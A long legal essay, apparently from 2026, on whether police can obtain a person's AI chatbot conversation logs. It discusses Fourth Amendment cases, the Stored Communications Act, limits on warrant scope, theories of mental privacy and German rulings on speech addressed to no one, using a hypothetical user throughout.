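*Chatrie* concerned location data, not an AI system, so a court could limit it to phone locations. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher on surveillance law, recalls in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital surveillance. Dana's lawyer would have to show that the Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* also applies to her log.

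Dana should easily meet the test of how revealing the data are. An investigator can infer from a phone's location that she visited a marriage counselor, but he can read in her log what she thinks of her marriage. However, a phone reports its position all day whether or not its owner has anything to hide, whereas the log contains only what Dana chose to type, and some people's logs hold little beyond recipes and spreadsheet formulas. That probably doesn't matter after *Chatrie*, because the Court refused to set a minimum amount of private information. Kagan pointed out that the police in the Court's leading wiretap case had obtained only 18 minutes of recordings. By that reasoning, police conduct a search when they obtain a single conversation, even a dull one.

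The test of sharing is harder. Chatrie's phone reported his location while he did other things, but Dana composed a message, sent it and waited for the reply. She wanted the provider's system to use her words, but she didn't want anyone at the company to read them or the company to keep them for the police. Whether she "shared" the conversation depends on which of these wishes a court thinks important.

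Kagan's opinion favors Dana on this point, though not conclusively. The government had argued that people can live without Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email, uploading a photo or adding a calendar entry, takes some deliberate act. She said people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". About half of American adults use chatbots, so typing a question to one is arguably ordinary phone use. Dana might have used a laptop, but it would be strange if her rights depended on which device she used.

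Two lawyers, Eduardo Suarez and Sara Mieczkowski, combine the two precedents in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). They use *Warshak* to establish that people have a privacy interest in stored content, and *Chatrie* to answer the claim that Dana gave up that interest by using the service. Each case fills a gap in the other. *Warshak* concerned a provider that passed messages between people, which a chatbot's provider doesn't do. But in *Chatrie*, Google was the only recipient of the location data, and the Court still protected it.

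### Gorsuch's property route

Gorsuch would drop the test of reasonable expectations, because he thinks judges have no good way to say what privacy people should expect. He would ask instead whether the government searched something that belonged to the person. Chatrie's agreement with Google called the location data "your information". He could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Gorsuch thought this made the data Chatrie's personal property, and so one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. He thought Chatrie still owned the data while Google held it, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet.

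Chat logs fit this account rather well. Dana wrote her half of the conversation, she can download or delete it, and "papers" describes it better than it describes a list of coordinates. Her claim would be weaker if the provider's terms gave the company broad rights over what she typed, although Gorsuch observed that tenants have Fourth Amendment rights in homes they don't own.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the property argument failed even for Chatrie, because Google had given the police a spreadsheet of facts about where people had been, and nobody owns facts. Alito argued that if Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, the police could have asked the proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union. This objection wouldn't work against Dana, because detectives would want the conversation itself, which is closer to taking the memoir. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself,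 and for now his approach is more useful as a secondary argument.

### The case that Dana shared her words

Alito mainly argued that *Miller* already covered the case. A bank does business with its customers and uses the information they give it, rather than just storing it. Google likewise offered Location History in exchange for data it could use for purposes such as targeting advertising, and it warned users that it might share data with law enforcement. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the dissent. In a passage that no other justice joined, Alito added that a person's Google search history falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine".

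That passage matters for AI conversations because a search query is the closest older equivalent of a prompt. State courts disagree about whether search queries are private. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, according to Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy. The Colorado Supreme Court had ruled the other way in *People v. Seymour* (2023), but under the state constitution. Kagan did not answer Alito's question about search history.

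Kerr filed a brief supporting the government before the decision, and in it he separates two ways people use online services. Someone who puts files in an online account is renting a kind of locker and has Fourth Amendment rights in the contents. Kerr accepts *Warshak* on this ground and cites a 2025 appeals court decision that protected files in a Dropbox account. Someone who knowingly reveals information to another party takes the risk that the party will repeat it. Kerr's examples are remarks to an undercover agent, records given to a bank and numbers dialed on a telephone. He would apply *Carpenter* only when modern life leaves people no real choice about generating the data.

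Location History failed Kerr's locker test because users lacked control. Google generated the records, and users could delete entries but apparently couldn't change them or store anything else there. Dana has more control because she decides what goes into her log. The lease she uploaded on Monday looks very much like a document in a locker. Her Saturday question, which contains the confession detectives want, is different because she addressed it to the system and wanted an answer. Under Kerr's distinction, she would be storing the lease in a locker but making the confession to someone else.

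Employees and contractors may also read what users type. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Prosecutors could quote that argument in a later criminal case. The lawyers on the panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a user who connects plug-ins or layers of AI agents might lose a reasonable expectation of privacy, because so many entities may have access to the data.

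Supporters of the private-papers view have reasonable answers to most of this. Telephone companies could listen to calls when the Supreme Court first protected those calls from wiretaps, and email providers scan messages for spam and malware. The possibility that an employee will see something has never been enough on its own to remove protection. If people don't know that contractors read their conversations, as the class action alleges, it is hard to say they knowingly took the risk. As for the terms of service, Kerr himself argues that a private contract can't create or extinguish Fourth Amendment rights. OpenAI has also described its users' expectations differently in court. When newspapers suing it for copyright infringement demanded chat logs, it compared the logs to Gmail messages, which it said "no court" would make Google hand over by the million, according to Bloomberg Government's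 *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

The answer about human review is the weakest of these. The court in *Warshak* left open whether a broad enough agreement could defeat a customer's expectation of privacy, for example if the provider said it would monitor all email. Some AI providers monitor conversations for signs of danger and tell users so. A court could decide that routine, announced monitoring makes a chatbot company more like the bank in *Miller*. I think most judges who take *Chatrie* seriously will resist that conclusion, because it would let a company's safety policy determine its users' constitutional rights. However, no binding decision yet prevents it.

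### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Investigators have mostly asked for warrants, apparently because the Stored Communications Act generally requires one for the contents of communications. The Act covers companies that let users send or receive electronic communications and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. To get Dana's conversation under the Act, police would have to address whether a conversation with software is a communication with contents and whether a chatbot company falls into either category.

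Richard Salgado, who formerly ran Google's law enforcement team, and Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt counts as content "even if there is no second party". Pfefferkorn, who quotes them, adds an argument from web browsing. Someone who visits a website is communicating with a computer, and courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have also treated search queries and web form entries as contents. Pfefferkorn sees no reason to treat prompts differently, and thinks the replies count too, since they also convey the substance of the exchange. Brookings likewise lists OpenAI among the communications providers that the 1986 legislation covers.

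The government seems to agree. The agent who sought the September 2025 warrant for the Sherlock Holmes prompt cited the sections of the Act on compelled disclosure. Pfefferkorn admits that this may be weak evidence, because the agent could have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

Even if the Act applies, its wording leaves gaps. Congress wrote it when people downloaded their email and companies stored it only briefly. Pell and Salgado (2026) explain in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, on some readings, police need no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. Dana read the reply to her Saturday question within seconds, and the whole exchange would pass the 180-day mark about six months later. *Warshak* closes these gaps where it applies, but only because the Constitution overrides the statute.

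The Act's rules for companies that store or process data protect content only if the company holds it solely to provide those services and isn't authorized to access it for other purposes. A provider that uses conversations to train future models may have such authorization, so a prosecutor could argue that the rules don't protect those conversations. A court could avoid this problem by placing the provider in the Act's other category.

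Federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in California, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The company wanted the court to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, and relied partly on the Act. Corley ordered the release of the conversations in early December 2026, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports.

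Kyla Lee's *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, concludes from the order that what people type to a chatbot is a company's record, in which they can't claim the same privacy interest. The order doesn't go that far. It concerned public access to documents in a civil lawsuit, where a company that wants secrecy has to justify it, and Corley found that OpenAI had not. She did not rule that police may read chat logs without a warrant. Still, her finding suggests that the Act's coverage isn't settled.

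If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, Dana would lose both the statutory warrant rule and the Act's limits on what companies may disclose voluntarily. The Fourth Amendment wouldn't replace those limits, because it binds only the government and those acting for it. But the Act's definitions of a provider also help determine which companies fall under other surveillance laws, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Pervaiz (2026) points out. Section 702 lets US agencies compel providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A reading of the Act that protects Dana from detectives could therefore expose a user in Berlin to surveillance by American intelligence agencies.

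### Policies and warrants so far

While the law remains unsettled, the privacy of AI conversations depends a good deal on what legal process providers require before disclosing them. OpenAI's policy is to disclose the content of conversations to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". It also requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, according to Stanford CIS (2025). xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy of requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". On its face, this would let the company hand over a conversation in response to a subpoena, which police or prosecutors can often issue without a judge. Companies can also change their policies at any time.

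Pfefferkorn reports at least one case in which the FBI served a warrant on xAI and obtained a suspect's Grok prompts. The agents already knew who the suspect was and could name the account, so this was not a reverse warrant. The warrant is under seal, so outsiders can't see what legal authority it cites or how much of the account it covers.

More is public about *United States v. Kim*, a Manhattan fraud case in which prosecutors have charged Richard Kim, the former head of Zero Edge, with lying to investors and misusing their money. Shortly before his trial, they obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records. On June 15, 2026, his lawyers asked the judge to quash it, arguing that it was too broad, had the wrong dates and would expose his preparations for his defense, according to Matthew Russell Lee's *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (2026).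 The judge, Lorna Schofield, told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. Later that month she refused to quash the warrant. She did not decide whether the records were privileged and left Kim free to object to particular items later, Suarez and Mieczkowski report.

*Kim* doesn't settle whether the government needs a warrant for a chat log, since the government had one. The case is more informative about what happens after a warrant is issued. Kim had lawyers, knew about the warrant and objected before OpenAI complied, which few suspects can do, but the objection failed.

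In May, the Congressional Research Service noted a lack of federal rulings on chat logs, and *Chatrie* did not change that. Two weeks after the decision, Suarez and Mieczkowski still described the area as unsettled. Courts may take a while to fill the gap, because when investigators have a warrant, a judge can rule on whether it was adequate without deciding whether they needed one. As long as investigators keep getting warrants, defendants will have few chances to establish that warrants are required.

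### A warrant for the whole account

A warrant requirement therefore gives Dana less protection than it seems to. Suppose detectives show a judge good evidence that she discussed the overtime claim with the chatbot. The judge signs a warrant for "all records associated with the account", and the provider sends everything. The detectives may want only what she typed on Saturday, but to find it they have to go through Monday's threat to report the landlord, Wednesday's remarks about the marriage, and everything else she has typed since she opened the account. Participants in the study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had about 160 conversations each on average, and heavy users have far more.

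Federal rules allow officers to copy a large body of electronic data first and search it afterwards for the material that the warrant describes. The practice began with computers, because officers could not practically search a hard drive on site. It makes less sense for a chat log, which the provider could divide by date before sending anything. Officers who find evidence of a different crime during the search may also be able to use it, under a rule that lets police seize incriminating things in plain view. Courts disagree about how far that rule applies to digital files.

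The comparison with private papers is most useful for limiting how much a search can cover. Probable cause to read the Saturday conversation does not by itself justify reading the Wednesday one. The officers in *Entick* took papers in bulk and looked for the seditious ones later. The founders objected to searches of that kind, which is why the Fourth Amendment requires warrants to describe the particular things to be seized.

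Date limits are the easiest to apply. The detectives know when the colleague filed the claim, so the warrant could cover the two weeks on either side, and the provider could apply the limit without reading the conversations. But a date limit works badly for long schemes. If the colleague had padded his hours for three years, the relevant period would cover most of Dana's log.

Limits by subject come closer to what a judge has approved but are harder to carry out. A keyword search for "overtime" would miss the conversation if Dana had written only about "the extra hours". A person or a program could sort conversations by topic instead, but people change the subject, and a confession may turn up halfway through a request for spreadsheet help. Anyone who checks the sorting has to read the private material the limit was supposed to protect.

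One remedy is to use filter teams, officials outside the investigation who remove privileged material before the investigators see the rest. The defense lawyer Ernesto Cerimele proposes them in Warren's *Navigating the Carpenter Trap* (2026), a podcast interview. Filter teams could also remove conversations unrelated to the case, even if they are not privileged. Cerimele would also limit warrants by timeframe, keyword and topic, and would borrow minimization from wiretap practice, which requires agents listening to a call to try not to record talk unrelated to the crime. Filter teams take time and money, and defense lawyers often distrust them because they work for the same government as the investigators.

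Wiretap law offers another useful model. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court objected to an order that let police bug an office for two months, because they could keep listening after they had what they came for and could extend the order without fresh probable cause. As Kerr stresses, the Court did not rule out all warrants for bugging. It explained what a tighter warrant would need. A judge could similarly authorize a search of a few weeks of a chat log first, requiring detectives to return with reasons if they wanted more. Elsewhere, Kerr argues for restricting how the government uses data that falls outside a warrant, which would help when officers can't avoid seeing it.

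Prosecutors can fairly object that people rarely label their crimes and that evidence of intent is often scattered. A man who asks about life insurance in March and about sedatives in June may have asked two innocent questions or planned a murder, and an investigator with only one of the conversations couldn't tell. In *Andresen v. Maryland*, the Court allowed prosecutors to use a man's business records against him and also considered the breadth of the warrants. It held that investigators of a complicated fraud may have to piece together many small items, and that the complexity of a scheme "may not be used as a shield to avoid detection" when the state has probable cause. A staged warrant answers this objection better than a fixed limit, because detectives who find the question about insurance could use it to seek the June conversations.

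Some courts may require more precise warrants for chat logs because the logs record thinking and expression. In *Seymour*, the Colorado court held that a warrant for search history must meet "scrupulous exactitude", since what people look up bears on freedom of expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that federal law also supports this requirement, and that it applies more strongly to a prompt than to a few search terms. The phrase comes from cases about the seizure of books, and judges would still have to work out what it requires for a chat log. At a minimum, it should rule out a warrant for "all records associated with the account" when detectives only want records from one weekend.

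Congress could settle several of these questions by statute. Pell and Salgado propose a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant for any content, regardless of its age or whether the user has opened it. They would also update the definition of "processing services" to fit modern systems, require notice to users, clarify providers' role in objecting, and create a right to have unlawfully obtained evidence excluded. They also address criminal defendants who need exculpatory content from a provider, as Dana's colleague might. Their proposal would resolve most doubts about whether the Act protects a prompt, though a warrant could still give the government access to an entire account.

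Members of the House have introduced a Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470). A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 4649, would update the privacy rules for communications that outside companies store. It went to the Judiciary Committee on June 1, 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 4649 (119th) Legislative Design* still listed it there. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

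## The view that thinking with AI should be protected as thought

Under the private-papers view, detectives can read any part of Dana's log if they give a judge good enough reasons. Some people think no reason should be good enough for certain parts. They would point to her Wednesday conversation about the job and her marriage. She was working out her decision as she typed, not recording one she had already made. If people can deliberate in a conversation, a detective who reads it comes close to reading a mind, and a warrant should not always be enough.

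The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones makes nearly this claim in *The state can read your mind*. He thinks the law still treats thought as something that goes on silently inside one person's head, as in Rodin's statue *The Thinker*. But people also think in crossed-out sentences, unsent emails, voice notes and exchanges with AI systems, and he writes that "[t]he expression can be the thinking". He would give exploratory, unfinished typing the absolute protection that human-rights law gives to thoughts in the head. Elsewhere, he calls the wider idea "a right to think with technology", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Marc Blitz.

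The article opens with a weak example. In 2025 Britain's Technology Secretary had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations after a magazine requested them under freedom-of-information law. That law covers a minister's official work, and the public has a much better claim to read that than to read about Dana's marriage.

Others who worry about chat logs ask for less protection. The EFF, a digital-rights group, also compares the logs to diaries but asks only that the government get a warrant to obtain them. The idea that a warrant might not be enough is an old one. In a comment on brain scanning, the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, recalls that people once saw private papers as a record of their innermost thoughts, which the government could not seize even with a warrant. *Boyd* drew on that idea, and *Fisher* later rejected most of it.

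### Cognitive liberty

Much of the modern theory of mental privacy began with brain scanners. A scan is a physical measurement, like a blood test, but it might one day reveal what a suspect knows. In *Incriminating Thoughts*, Nita Farahany (2012) argued that the courts' division of evidence into testimonial and physical was inadequate for such cases, and proposed four categories instead. Identifying evidence consists of a person's characteristics, such as a fingerprint. Automatic evidence arises without conscious processing, as when a suspect's pulse jumps at a detective's question. Memorialized evidence consists of photographs, papers and memories that already exist. Uttered evidence is a person's response to something, whether spoken aloud or said silently to herself.

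Dana's log is memorialized evidence, which Farahany places outside the right against self-incrimination, "whether stored in the brain, in electronic circuits, or on paper" (quoted in Choi 2019, *The Privilege Against Cellphone Incrimination*). On this view, even a memory that a machine could read directly would be unprotected. Her reason, given in *Incriminating Thoughts*, is that the right serves as an excuse for silence, which spares a suspect from having to choose between lying, contempt of court and convicting herself. Dana doesn't face that choice when a detective copies her log from a server.

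In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), a Judicature interview about her 2023 book, Farahany recalls concluding that neither the Fourth nor the Fifth Amendment was likely to protect people adequately from machines that bypass the conscious person. She proposed cognitive liberty, which she defines as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes the freedom to change one's own mind, for example by drinking wine or getting a law degree, and protection from others who want to read or change it.

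Farahany's definition includes both mental privacy and freedom of thought. Mental privacy covers a wide range of information about a person's mind, but it is a relative right, which society's interests can outweigh. Freedom of thought is absolute, but she calls it much narrower, "only about literally what you're thinking or seeing in your mind". On these definitions, Dana's log falls under mental privacy. Farahany also says that threats to cognitive liberty go well beyond brain sensors, and she wants to protect a space of "private rumination", which describes the Wednesday conversation fairly well. Her theory therefore supports strong protection for the log, but a court could still order its disclosure for a strong enough reason.

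"Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology" (2017), by the bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Ienca and Andorno thought existing privacy law was poorly suited to brain data, partly because the information is hard to separate from the brain activity that produces it. A chat log, by contrast, is easy to separate from Dana, since it sits in a data center and she can ask the company to delete it.

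Another line of argument starts from mental control. *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010) begins with the intuition that the police must not pull incriminating thoughts out of an unwilling suspect's mind, and argues that the usual explanations of the right to silence fail to account for it. Most people probably share this intuition, but reading a log of what someone typed to an AI system last week takes nothing out of that person's head today. To bring the log under any of these theories, someone has to show that it was literally part of the person's thinking.

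### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for that conclusion comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down everything important. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind. They argue that it would be arbitrary to deny this merely because the notebook is outside his skull.

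They don't say this of every notebook. Otto's has four features that make it count, and an AI conversation has them only in part.

Otto relies on his notebook constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. Some people now use an AI system this way, but Dana, who used hers three times in a week, does not.

The information in Otto's notebook is also directly available to him. Dana can search her old chats on her phone in seconds, and the memory feature may bring up facts about her without her asking. However, the provider can suspend her account or replace the model, while the shop that sold Otto his notebook can't take it away or change it.

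Otto trusts his notebook automatically, as Inga trusts her memory. Dana probably trusts her own earlier messages this way, but she has good reason to check the system's replies. A user who accepted every reply without question would come closer to meeting the condition. This is awkward for people who want to protect independent thinking, because the less critically a user thought, the more of the machine's output would count as part of her own mind.

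Finally, the information is in the notebook because Otto once consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to insist on this condition. It excludes the system's replies, at least when Dana first sees them, and some of her own messages. In the conversation about the job, for example, she may have typed "I should just leave him" to see how it looked, without accepting it.

These conditions concern stored beliefs, but defenders of the thought view care more about deliberation. Clark and Chalmers give an example of that too. Tetris players rotate a falling block on the screen to see where it fits, because this is faster than rotating it in their heads. Dana's redrafting of her letter looks similar, since she puts a sentence on the screen, sees what is wrong with it and tries another.

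But a Tetris block, unlike an AI system, doesn't suggest where it should go. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) give the example of a calculator, which arguably relieves us of arithmetic more than it improves our ability to do it. They acknowledge that the extended mind thesis challenges this distinction. When the system drafts a whole letter to the landlord, it is closer to the calculator. Erler and Müller also describe proposals for a Socratic AI adviser that would prompt users to think more carefully about moral questions instead of telling them what to do. Dana's Saturday conversation was partly like this, and in those parts it is more plausible that she was doing the thinking.

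McCarthy-Jones also appeals to Socrates and to the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls the idea that we can think by ourselves a "solipsistic illusion". This supports the claim that Dana thinks in conversation, but it applies equally to her conversations with her sister, and courts can make the sister testify about those. Anyone who wants to treat the chat log as thought for this reason must either protect conversations between friends too or explain why a conversation with software is more like private thought. The natural explanation is that no other person was there, and German courts have given legal force to a similar idea.

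Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are among the philosophers who reject the extended mind. They argue that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, it doesn't follow that the law should protect thinking with AI as thought. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and tearing up Otto's notebook would be rather like damaging his memory. But a detective who copies the notebook leaves his memory intact, so objecting to the copying requires a separate argument about mental privacy. The law also doesn't exempt everything that is part of a person, since police can take blood with a warrant.

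### Choi's proposal for phones

Bryan Choi, a law professor, proposes a related legal rule, which would treat a phone as an extension of its owner's mind. The right against self-incrimination would then bar the state from compelling the owner to unlock it, whether with a passcode or a finger. Choi builds on the Supreme Court's remark in *Riley v. California*, repeated in *Carpenter*, that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". He adds that, besides files, an unlocked phone shows which apps the owner was using, in what order, and the notes she had half written when police took it.

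Kerr (2018), in *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, takes the opposite view. Like the New Jersey court in *Andrews*, he would let the state compel a suspect to unlock a phone once it can prove independently that the suspect knows the password. He thinks this is also sensible policy when nearly everyone carries a device with an extremely strong lock. Choi expects him to object that the proposed rule would make it harder for police to get evidence they could otherwise reach with a warrant.

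Choi replies that data that never leaves a phone can do no more harm than "an idle murderous thought", and that most data does leave, so police could still get it from the people and companies that receive it. Choi also argues that if the state wanted to rescue a victim rather than prosecute someone, it could grant the phone's owner immunity and compel her to unlock it.

The first reply makes the proposal easier to accept but removes most of its value for Dana. Choi accepts that data loses its protection once it reaches the outside world, as a thought does when someone communicates it. Dana's conversation left her phone when she pressed send. Choi's rule would protect a user who ran an AI system entirely on her phone, but not one who ran the same system on a laptop, because he limits it to phones. Protection for the same deliberation could therefore depend on the device, much as it does under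 the act-of-production cases. The rule would also let the state demand specific files it already knew about.

### Intellectual privacy

Neil Richards, an American law professor, offers a reason to protect Dana's conversation that doesn't depend on where her mind ends. In "Intellectual Privacy" (2008) and a later book, he argues that free speech is of little use to people who haven't been free to work out what they want to say. New ideas are often half-formed, embarrassing or wrong, and people who think someone is watching tend to keep to safe, conventional ones. He therefore wants to protect the thinking, reading and confidential conversations with trusted people that come before public speech.

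Richards's theory suits an AI conversation better than the extended mind does, because it still applies when someone or something replies. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* likens using a chatbot both to bouncing ideas off a friend and to writing in a notebook. Richards would protect both activities, whereas philosophers of mind would have to choose between the comparisons. His theory also explains why the early drafts of Dana's letter to her landlord deserve more protection than the one she sent. In the drafts, she wrote a threat about the tax office and then decided against it.

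The theory gives only limited support to people who want absolute protection, for two reasons. First, it rests partly on the factual claim that people hold back when they expect others to read their words, so its strength depends on evidence about how they behave. Second, Richards argues for a higher threshold before the state may watch intellectual activity, not for a ban. His argument leads to something like the strict warrant requirements that the Colorado court set for search histories in *Seymour*. A supporter of the private-papers view could accept those requirements without calling the log thought.

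### Freedom of thought in treaties

Human-rights law is the obvious source of protection that no warrant can override. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict the outward expression of a belief (the *forum externum*) for reasons such as public safety or the rights of others, but they may never restrict the inner freedom to think (the *forum internum*), even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has said that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

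The Covenant doesn't define thought, and courts have rarely needed to. Ahmed Shaheed made the first attempt within the UN to set out the right in full when he was its independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021) proposes that the right has four parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and states should foster conditions in which people can think freely.

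One paragraph of Shaheed's report describes, but does not endorse, a growing body of opinion that diaries, search histories and the contents of phones may be thought, not only expressions of it. Writers who want to protect chat logs like to cite this paragraph, which also mentions people with dementia who use their phones as a substitute for memory, as Otto used his notebook. Shaheed observes that absolute protection for some forms of expression "raises complications", including in the justice system, and that the right to privacy already gives these records qualified protection. He also warns that counting expressions of thought as thought may stretch the right to freedom of thought too far.

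The ban on punishing thoughts is more definite, and it applies clearly to AI conversations. Shaheed applies it to fantasies and intentions that a person never carries out. If Dana had only asked whether it would be wrong to approve a padded claim, and had then refused to approve it, a state that punished her for the question would be punishing a thought. But she did approve the claim, and a prosecutor who uses the conversation to prove that is seeking to punish her for the approval. The ban therefore gives her no objection to the evidence, and she would have to rely on the first part of the right.

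*Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human-rights office of the European security organization OSCE, goes a little further. It describes thought as an activity that should proceed unhindered and stresses that people develop thoughts in interaction with others. The brief leaves open when mental privacy deserves absolute protection and when the ordinary, qualified right to privacy is enough. It does pass on criteria from academic writing, such as the severity and method of the intrusion, the kind of mental content it reveals, the person's vulnerability and the other side's power.

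By these criteria, the conversation about Dana's marriage would have a stronger claim to protection than the one about overtime, and a prisoner's or child's conversation would have a stronger claim than either. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with an absolute right. A court that weighs severity, content and context to decide whether the right applies is already doing much of the balancing that the right was supposed to rule out.

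Canada's Supreme Court has come closer than most courts to treating private writing as thought. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a challenge to the ban on possessing child pornography, it remarked that "in many cases, our thoughts become choate only through their expression", which Shaheed quotes. The remark means that these thoughts take definite shape only when we express them. The Court upheld the ban, but made an exception for written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. An AI conversation fits this exception badly, since the system writes half of it and the provider keeps a copy. The exception also limits only what the state may punish someone for possessing, so it doesn't stop police from reading a private text as evidence of another crime.

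Dana could not use Article 18 directly in an American court, because the United States ratified the Covenant on the condition that its courts could not enforce it without further legislation.

### The protected core in German law

German courts give absolute protection to a core area of private life, which the state may not enter for any reason. They derive this protection from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of the personality. Outside the core, they weigh a person's privacy against the public interest, including the seriousness of the crime. It is difficult to decide what belongs in the core, and the courts have had to do so in murder trials.

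*Tagebuch* (1989), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), considered whether diary-like notes belong to the protected core of private life. A man accused of murder had written the notes before the killing. The eight judges split evenly. Four held that by writing his thoughts down, he had let them out of the inner area he controlled and risked others getting hold of them. The notes were therefore outside the core, and the state could use them if the public interest was important enough. The other four saw the notes as an exercise of freedom of thought and gave great weight to the writer's wish to keep them private. In their view, a man's struggle with himself did not become less personal because he had written it down. The court could not find a violation on a tied vote, so the notes could be used as evidence.

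The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) later considered thoughts that were spoken rather than written. BGH (2005) concerned a farmer who was beaten to death in 1998. Five years later, police bugged the suspect's single room in a rehabilitation clinic. A colleague phoned to say that detectives had been asking whether he was aggressive. After the call, alone and agitated, he exclaimed that he should have shot him in the head. The trial court took this as regret about how he had killed the farmer and convicted him of murder partly on that basis.

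The BGH overturned the murder conviction. It accepted that the trial court could reasonably read the outburst as referring to the killing, and that conversations about a crime someone has committed normally fall outside the core. But that rule concerns conversations with other people. A man talking to himself voices fears, feelings and self-instructions that come up unbidden, and this man had not put them in any lasting form. The court also relied on the fact that the clinic room served as his home.

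BGH (2011) extended the protection to a car. A woman had disappeared in 2007 and police never found her body. They bugged her estranged husband's car and recorded him talking to himself over several days, including a remark that "we" had killed her. A Cologne court convicted him, his sister and her husband of murder. The BGH set aside all three convictions and ordered a new trial without the recordings. It listed five features that together put the husband's words in the core:

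- he was communicating only with himself
- he was not speaking in public
- he may not have been aware that he was speaking
- his words were identical with his inner thoughts
- the words were fleeting.

The court described the core as a last retreat where people can be occupied with themselves without fear that the state is watching. It did not matter that he had talked about a murder.

### Is a chat talk to oneself?

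Both rulings predate chatbots. Suppose that Dana lived in Cologne and that her lawyer relied on the five features. She was not speaking in public, and late on a Saturday night she presumably felt unobserved. The other features are harder to establish. The communication was not one-way, because the system answered her. She may have typed without much care, but she could hardly have been unaware that she was typing. Her words may have been close to her thoughts, but she had to arrange them so that the system could follow, and the BGH distinguishes talking to oneself from conversation partly because the speaker isn't trying to be understood. Her message was also not fleeting, because the provider stored it.

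Dana's best argument comes from the earlier case. BGH interprets "conversation" in the German statute on bugging homes to mean remarks that the speaker intends other people to notice, and it quotes the legislature's view that remarks not meant for others will usually belong to the core. Dana didn't intend anyone to read her question. If software isn't an "other", she was alone in the relevant sense, and the replies were more like an echo than a second speaker. A court might well answer that she chose a company's service because it would understand her and respond.

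A German court would probably treat Dana's log as something like a diary. The disagreement of 1989 would remain unresolved, but even if the log fell outside the core, the court would consider how serious her offense was. In 1964 the BGH kept a diary out of a perjury trial after weighing the writer's privacy against the public interest. A court that would admit a diary to prove murder might exclude one that proves a padded overtime claim. Under American law, a valid warrant for Dana's log does not generally depend on whether her offense is serious enough to justify reading about her private life. Reformers could borrow the German practice of weighing the offense against privacy without deciding whether a chat log is thought.

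### Objections

Most critics start by arguing that typing is expression. Dana chose words and sent them to a company's computer, and human-rights law allows states to limit expression. McCarthy-Jones replies that expression can be the thinking. That is true of much writing, but it is also true of letters, arguments at home and meetings, and no legal system could put all of those beyond the reach of a court. The German rulings suggest a narrower reply. They protect words that are addressed to nobody, so they don't have to protect everything that helps people think, but a chat log may not qualify.

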